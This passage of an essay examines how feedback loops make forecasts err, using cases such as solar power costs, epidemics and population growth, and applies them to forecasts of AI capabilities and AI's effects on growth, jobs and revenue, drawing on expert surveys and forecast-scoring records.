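Neither technology lifted long-run growth in income per person above about 2% a year. Each new technology may have replaced the fading contribution of an earlier one, in which case growth would have slowed without it. Steady growth is therefore good evidence that one powerful technology needn't speed up growth, but it doesn't show that electricity had little effect.

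### Solar power

Solar panels get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them, and people install more panels as they get cheaper. The engineer Theodore Wright found in 1936 that aircraft costs fell by a constant percentage each time total production doubled, and solar panels have followed the same rule for more than forty years, with a fall of about 20% per doubling:

cost = starting cost × 0.8^(number of doublings of total production)

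The price of solar panels, adjusted for inflation, fell from about $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019. This is an example of learning by deployment, in which factories improve their methods partly through practice.

Official outlooks repeatedly underestimated the growth of solar power. In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, expected the world to have 244 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030, but the world passed that figure in 2016. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, but the cost fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, the average projection implied a total decline of 23%, but costs fell by about 80%.

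The forecasters mostly assumed the cost trend would flatten regardless of sales. With low sales in the model, the cost stayed high, and the high cost justified the forecast of low sales. The agency has a partial defence, because its scenarios describe what would happen under governments' stated policies, and several governments later subsidised solar far more than they had announced. Those subsidies came from outside the loop between sales and cost, and helped to start it.

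The data can't show how much of the fall in panel costs came from deployment. When production grows by a steady percentage each year, a cost that falls with each doubling of production looks the same as one that falls with time. The graph would look just as smooth if research elsewhere had made panels cheaper and people had bought more as a result. The distinction matters to a government that wants to lower costs by paying for more installations. The loop continues, though crowded grids and low midday electricity prices have begun to limit it in some places.

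### Epidemics

In an epidemic, people who see others fall ill start to avoid infection. This is a balancing loop like the one Malthus described, but much faster. Suppose each infected person infects three others when nobody takes precautions, and that people become more careful as cases rise, so the number falls to 3 / (1 + cases/1,000). Starting from ten cases, extending the early tripling gives a forecast of about 590,000 after ten rounds of infection. With the caution included, cases level off near 2,000, because at that level each person infects exactly one other. After three rounds, the forecast that ignores caution is only about 13% higher than the one that includes it.

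In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by the following January, including unreported ones, if behaviour and outside help stayed the same. The whole epidemic produced about 28,600 reported cases in West Africa. Foreign aid, safer burials and local caution helped limit the epidemic, and the estimate may have helped bring in the aid. In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody did anything about it, a condition they called unlikely. Both forecasts depended on conditions that did not hold.

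Forecasts that left out people's reaction to the epidemic were too high, but another model's forecast was too low because it assumed too strong a reaction. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, fitted a hump-shaped curve to the epidemics in Wuhan and Italy and applied it to the early American figures. According to Roodman, the institute did not model how the virus spread. In early April 2020 it expected about 60,000 American deaths by August, but there were more than 150,000. Wuhan had a far stricter lockdown than any American state, so the curve reflected a stronger reaction than Americans had.

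### What the cases can say about AI

| Case | What fed back on what | What forecasters held fixed | Direction of the error | What ended or limited the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population, Malthus | Too many people lowered wages and delayed marriages | Pace of improvement in farming | Food supply too low | Invention outran it, then birth rates fell |
| Population, von Foerster | More people, more inventions, more food, more people | How people respond to being better off | Too high, after thirty good years | Falling birth rates |
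| Computer chips | Better chips improved design tools, and roadmaps guided investment | The doubling time | Pace about right, research cost too low | Cost of research, physical limits |
| Electricity and computers | Reorganised firms gained more and bought more | How firms organise work | Gains expected too early, then dismissed too soon | Time needed to reorganise |
| Solar power | More panels lowered costs, and lower costs sold more panels | A slow fall in costs | Too low | Still running |
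| Epidemics | More infections made people careful | People's behaviour | Too high without a reaction, too low with a borrowed one | The reaction itself |

Some of these forecasts were too low and others too high, partly because the feedback loops differed. Forecasts that leave out a self-reinforcing loop are too low while the loop runs, as with solar power, and forecasts that leave out a balancing loop are too high, as with Ebola. The direction of the error also depends on when the forecast is checked. A forecast that includes a self-reinforcing loop will be too high once something stops the loop, as von Foerster's was.

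AI has something in common with each of these cases. Like the human population before 1960, AI systems could produce ideas that make more AI systems possible. Companies can add AI workers by buying computers, so the falling birth rates that ended the population feedback loop wouldn't affect this one. This is the best reason to take the ancient acceleration seriously as a guide to AI's effects, but it depends on AI doing nearly all the work that people do. The chip industry is the closest precedent for having to raise research spending just to maintain the pace of progress, and AI laboratories now announce targets much as chipmakers did.

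Outside the laboratories, the closest match is electricity, because firms have to reorganise before AI helps them much, and most have barely started. Unlike electric motors, AI can help write the new procedures, which could shorten the delay. As with solar panels, lower prices bring in more users, and revenue from users pays for the next round of improvement. People can also react against AI, as they do to a disease, through laws, strikes or votes like the ones against data centres in November. These effects could all occur at once and act on different quantities, so a forecast of AI capabilities could be too low in the same year that a forecast of AI's effect on GDP was too high.

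Two of the six forecasts in the table, those for food and solar power, were plainly too low. If the six were a random sample of similar cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of forecasts that are too low would run from 4% to 78%. But the sample is not random, because people remember processes that took off and writers pick cases that suit their argument. Suppose 100 technologies had a loop of this kind and ten took off. If writers remember eight of those ten and four of the 90 that stalled, two thirds of the remembered cases took off, compared with 10% of all cases.

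In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000. It had 104. Reactors became more expensive as more were built, designs changed and safety rules tightened. A forecaster who used nuclear power as the model for a new energy technology would have concluded that official outlooks are too high, while one who used solar would have concluded that they are too low.

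A single case can still disprove a claim that something never happens. Solar power shows that careful official forecasts can miss a fast change for a decade, and world population shows that a trend can stop accelerating after centuries of acceleration. In each case, some quantity also gave an earlier signal than the headline figure did, such as the growth rate of population or the number of researchers per doubling. The cases offer very little help in estimating the size or date of an acceleration in AI. Hanson's doubling time of one to two weeks is the most precise number anyone has taken from this history, and it comes from three jumps, measured largely with population figures that their compilers admitted were partly guesswork.

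## Ways to forecast under feedback

Several methods can improve a forecast when feedback may be present, even without a reliable precedent. They fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them.

### Say what stays fixed

The easiest method is to list, next to the forecast, everything it treats as constant. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 percentage points a year is more useful with a note that it assumes AI gets no cheaper for ten years and research doesn't speed up. A reader who knows that AI has become cheaper can change that assumption and keep the rest. Readers can also get an idea from the note of which way the forecast will err, as they could have with forecasts of solar power.

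The weakness of listing a forecast's assumptions is that forecasters can list only the ones they notice. In 1960, for example, hardly anyone would have listed "people will have large families however rich they become" as an assumption of a population forecast.

### Forecast for each level of AI capability

Conditional forecasts can separate what AI will be able to do from what it will do to the economy. A person who has no idea how good AI will be in 2030 can still estimate how fast the economy would grow if AI could do most office work by then, and how fast if it couldn't. Readers can then assign their own probabilities to the two cases.

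Karger and colleagues used this design in a survey of 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. Only about 3% of the invited experts finished it. Respondents considered three descriptions of AI in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
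- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days.

AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual US GDP growth for 2045 to 2049.

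| Group | Overall | If slow | If moderate | If rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy | 3.0% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| General public | 3.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% |

Every group's overall forecast for growth to 2030 was about 2.5%, compared with the 2.0% typical of government and private forecasters. If progress is rapid, the economists and AI specialists together expect growth of around 4% by 2050, and expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55%. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI, because participation also falls in the slow scenario as the population ages.

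The design lets a reader who disagrees with the economists about how fast AI will progress still use their growth forecasts. Their medians for growth to 2030 are 2.0% if progress is slow, 2.6% if moderate and 3.3% if rapid. Weighting these by the economists' own probabilities gives about 2.5%. A reader who gives rapid progress a 50% chance, moderate 40% and slow 10% gets about 2.9%, which is only 0.4 points higher even though the chance of rapid progress has more than tripled.

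### What the experts disagree about

Karger and colleagues measured this more formally. They fitted a probability curve to each economist's low, middle and high forecasts, pooled the curves, and split the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) by source. These are the shares for growth to 2030:

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% |
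| Economists expecting different growth in the same scenario | 16.1% |
| Gap between scenarios, as each economist sees it | 4.9% |
| Economists giving the scenarios different probabilities | 0.3% |

On these figures, the economists disagree far more about what capable AI would do to growth than about how soon it will arrive. Cunningham concluded the opposite in 2025. Both conclusions could be right for the people studied, since Cunningham's collection included forecasts of 10% to 30% annual growth, and Karger and colleagues say their sample may leave out the most extreme views in the industry.

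Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also biases the calculation. Suppose two economists both rule out rapid progress, and both expect growth of 2.0% if progress is slow and 2.6% if it is moderate. One is sure it will be slow and the other is sure it will be moderate. They disagree only about AI, but the calculation counts this as disagreement about economic effects. The bias looks small for 2030 because growth differs by only 0.6 points between the two scenarios. By a rough estimate, the bias accounts for about two of the 16 percentage points.

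The bias is harder to dismiss for 2050 because the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. Two people who agree about 2030 may disagree about whether AI will then keep speeding up its own development, and the calculation also counts that as a disagreement about the economy. Differences within the same scenario make up 40% of the spread in forecasts of labour force participation in 2050, and some of them may be disagreements about feedback.

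### Whether the respondents allowed for feedback

The rapid scenario already includes very fast research, so anyone who answered for it had to consider at least part of the loop. According to Karger and colleagues, economists agreed that AI's help with research had the most potential to raise GDP, and the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts often cited scientific breakthroughs. Economists most often attributed modest growth to slow and uneven adoption, like that of electricity and personal computers. Superforecasters relied mainly on past growth.

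Economists' forecasts show little sign of a feedback loop that keeps strengthening. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects economic growth of 3.3% a year to 2030 and 3.5% two decades later. The increase is small partly because fewer people would be working. Growth in output per hour rises more, from 3.2% a year to 4.0%. But if research kept accelerating for twenty years, growth would probably rise by more than that, unless something else held it back.

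Economists may have had good reasons to expect such limits, since weak links and slow building projects could hold growth down for decades. They may also have relied too much on the past, as Karger and colleagues suggest, because the survey prominently displayed historical data. The survey had no separate question about feedback, so it can't show whether respondents considered a strong loop and rejected it or never thought about one. Asking them what share of research AI will do in 2040 would help distinguish these cases.

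A shorter version of the survey, given to a different panel in February 2026, tested how far views about AI carry over into growth forecasts. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original survey, but the median forecast of growth to 2030 was still 2.5%. That is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which ten extra percentage points of probability add only about 0.1 points to growth.

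### Conditional forecasts are not causal ones

A conditional forecast can mislead someone who reads it as the effect of AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer might be yes because a bad economy helped them win, even if electing them would not harm the economy. Likewise, rapid AI progress is more likely if investors have plenty of money, and their spending would also raise growth. The difference between growth forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress therefore includes the effect of that spending.

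Forecasters can reduce the problem by adding conditions, such as by comparing rapid and slow progress at the same level of investment. But ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to consider. An AI forecaster could attempt them all, though Alexander knows of no study of how well this works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see the effect.

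### A pilot on the research loop

In a pilot in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters directly about feedback. The question was whether some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress in effective compute, which is how much more computing power the old methods would have needed to match a new model.

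The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The forecasters then estimated the chance if AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%, so most of the gap disappeared.

The two groups still disagreed widely about consequences. Superforecasters gave each extreme event, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year, less than a 0.5% chance, while experts gave each more than 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. As in the survey of economists, participants in the pilot agreed more about AI than about its effects, though 18 people are too few to establish much, and some interpreted the questions differently.

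### Model the loop

A forecaster can also use the elasticities from the earlier sections to estimate how strongly each step in a loop affects the next, then calculate the total effect. Such a model can show which measurement would reduce the uncertainty most, as Tadepalli's did for algorithmic efficiency. It can also predict an acceleration that has not started yet, which extrapolation cannot.

When the loop is strong, small errors in estimating the feedback change the forecast a great deal. If each trip round the loop returns 0.6 of the previous gain, the total gain is 2.5 times the original. If the true figure is 0.4, the total is about 1.7 times the original, and if it is 0.8, the total is five times. If those three values are equally likely, the average total is about 3.1 times, so a forecast that uses only the middle value is too low on average.

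### Average over regimes

When a feedback loop may or may not take hold, a forecaster can describe several regimes, meaning different ways the economy could behave, and give each a probability. The table gives an illustrative example for the next ten years. The last column multiplies the size of the economy in each regime by that regime's probability.

| Regime | Growth per year | Probability | Size after ten years (today = 1) | Contribution to the mean |
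|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past growth continues | 2.5% | 0.70 | 1.28 | 0.90 |
| AI raises growth | 5% | 0.25 | 1.63 | 0.41 |
| Strong feedback | 15% | 0.05 | 4.05 | 0.20 |
| All three | | 1.00 | | 1.51 |

The median economy is 1.28 times today's size, because the slowest regime has more than half of the probability. The mean is about 1.51 times. The strong-feedback regime has a 5% chance but accounts for about 60% of the difference between the mean and the median. Averaging the growth rates instead of the sizes would understate the mean, because the average rate of 3.75% gives an economy only 1.45 times today's size.

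Reporting only the median hides the feedback. Suppose new evidence raises the chance of strong feedback from 5% to 20% and lowers the chance of the middle regime by the same amount. The mean rises from 1.51 to 1.87, but the median stays at 1.28, the same as if strong feedback were impossible. The median doesn't change until the chance of past growth continuing drops below a half.

This helps to reconcile economists' median forecast in the 2026 survey, which was close to past growth, with a statement called "We Must Act Now", which over 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed that July. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the statement warns AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. The statement also calls for work on the economics of such AI and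 on institutions to steer it. Even Acemoglu signed it. Because it describes what "may" and "could" happen without giving probabilities, someone with the illustrative forecast above could sign it too.

None of the regimes produces an economy 1.51 times as large, which is a problem with using the mean. The mean is also sensitive to the least certain number, growth under strong feedback. If that growth were 30% instead of 15%, the mean would be about 2.0. Publishing the whole table is the most informative choice.

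A constant growth rate also describes feedback poorly. An economy that grew by 2.5% a year for five years and then by 29% a year for five years would end up about the same size as one that grew by 15% a year throughout. Five years of 2.5% growth would almost rule out steady 15% growth but give no evidence against a late acceleration.

### Forecast short spans and update often

Over one year, a feedback loop has little time to move the outcome away from the trend, and forecasters can soon correct their errors. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems on which human experts score 1, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test (forecast 88%, result 80.9%), and too low for OSWorld, which tests computer use (forecast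 60%, result 72.6%).

*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) makes a short-term forecast that is easy to score. For each of five kinds of ability, such as playing video games or organising logistics, its author named a task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If progress were faster than the author expected, AI would manage more of the harder tasks than those odds imply. The author checked all ten tasks in August, with help from AI models.

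AI makes it much cheaper to update forecasts often. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* covers systems that search for recent information and combine forecasts from several models. According to Alexander, a team of human superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI forecasters still have two weaknesses. They did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year ago, and they underestimate AI itself, as the best human forecasters do.

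As in the growth models, even frequent updates leave a forecaster behind if a process is speeding up. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of about $30 billion at the end of 2025, about 4.8 times the level a year earlier. A forecaster who extended that pace would have expected about $76 billion by July 2026. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion. Short-term forecasts also don't help someone who has to decide now whether to start a seven-year degree or build a power station.

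### Watch what would move first

Some quantities should change before the final outcome does, as the growth rate of world population did. Examples include the share of research spending that goes to running AI agents in forecasts of automated research, and the hiring of beginners in forecasts of jobs. The Canaries Dashboard, which Brynjolfsson built with ADP Research, tracks 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations almost in real time. Lichtenberg reports that it shows employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI shrinking by more than 4% a year, while the labour market as a whole looks calm.

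An early indicator is useful only if people agree in advance on what it would mean. One way to check is to ask forecasters how much each possible result would change their minds, as METR's pilot did. Success at month-long research projects would multiply the superforecasters' odds of an acceleration by about 2.5. A score of 1.4 on RE-Bench would change their odds little, because many of them expected AI to reach it anyway. Even success at the month-long projects would hardly change the experts' odds, but they said an acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

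Indicators can also mislead. Hiring of beginners can fall because the economy is weak, and some measures stop working once everyone uses AI, as METR's second trial of programmers showed. People may also disagree about what an indicator measures. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure to AI and found that they disagreed most about the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. The three measures based on estimates of what AI could do or on mentions of AI in job advertisements give higher figures than the two based on what people use AI for. Someone watching exposure for an early warning should therefore follow one measure over time, because switching between measures could look like a change in the economy.

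### The record so far

In October 2026, Todd scored about 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months typically took six to 18 months. The table gives examples, including one from Epoch AI's survey.

| Who made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
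|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium problem, around 2054 | September 2026 |
| Volunteers, mostly expecting fast progress | Three companies reach $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
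| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Todd | AI scores 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |

The Millennium problems are seven famous mathematics problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. Forecasters did badly even a few months ahead. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave it only a 5% chance of happening that year. Events with a 5% chance do happen, so this miss proves little by itself, but it is one of many in the same direction.

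The timing of the scoring exaggerates the pattern somewhat. Todd scored the forecasts in October, but many of them were for the end of 2026. Forecasts that AI has already beaten are clearly too low, while those that are too high can't be identified until the year ends. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue at the leading companies by December may turn out to be too high. The early misses are real, but a full count at the end of the year will probably look more balanced.

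### Neglected feedback or simpler errors

Neglected feedback could explain these misses, but so could old data or underestimates of investment. The timing of the misses, the forecasts' starting figures and the actual investment help to tell these explanations apart.

Progress sped up in 2024, but according to Anthropic's figures, AI did very little of the company's model development without close supervision until well into 2026. Feedback from automated research may therefore have contributed to the forecast errors of late 2026, but it can't explain much of the error in 2025.

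Simpler errors account for part of the rest. The volunteers in the table saw an outdated revenue figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Their median forecast implied growth of about 3.4 times. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains about half of the miss in proportional terms. Epoch AI concludes that the rest of the miss came mostly from revenue growing faster than the two to three times a year that many respondents extrapolated.

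Todd describes another simple mistake, which is to expect benchmark scores to keep rising by the same number of points. On several benchmarks, scores grew by a steady percentage, so a score that had gone from 10% to 20% was on trend to reach 40% next, not 30%. Todd had corrected this by the end of 2025 and reports better forecasts afterwards. That is some evidence against a strong feedback loop, which would have pushed scores above the corrected forecasts too, but it rests on few forecasts over less than a year.

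Investment is harder to separate from feedback. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent about $448 billion on capital in 2025. A group with SpaceX in place of Oracle plans to spend up to $828 billion in 2026. Someone who expected spending to level off would have expected slower progress, even if they understood the research loop perfectly. But investment and AI revenue also drive each other, so underestimating investment can mean neglecting that feedback loop, even though it doesn't involve AI doing research.

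Forecasters would have to predict computing power and AI capability separately to settle the question. If they predicted computing power correctly but underestimated capability, the likely cause would be better algorithms, and automated research could be one reason the algorithms improved. In METR's pilot, two groups forecast the parts of effective compute separately. Both thought a sharp acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely, and that improvements after a model's main training run were the part most likely to speed up. Those forecasts run to 2029, so their results will be more informative than anything in the current record.

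### Slower effects than capabilities

Forecasts of AI's wider effects have often been too high. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of claims people made about that year, marks as false a prediction that the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within about six months. The volunteers in Epoch AI's survey expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%. AI's effects on GDP and employment are still small. According to Todd, events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, although that scenario underestimated revenue.

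Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models get more impressive as fast as optimists expect, but more useful only as fast as sceptics expect. Revenue is the main evidence against the second part, because customers pay for what they find useful.

The measured use of AI helps explain how revenue could grow so fast while GDP hardly changed. Most forecasters on Todd's panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. If AI saved a quarter of the time on those tasks, the saving would have built up to about 1.4% of working time over about three years. That is less than half a percentage point a year, which is easy to miss among the economy's ordinary ups and downs.

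Annualised revenue of $100 billion is also small, at about a third of one percent of American GDP, and some of it comes from other countries. If it tripled every year from July 2026, it would reach about 3% of today's GDP by mid-2028 and 9% by mid-2029. Growth at that pace would soon be hard to reconcile with forecasts that AI adds only a few hundredths of a percentage point a year. If revenue growth slowed well before then, those forecasts could still be right, regardless of AI's scores on mathematics tests.
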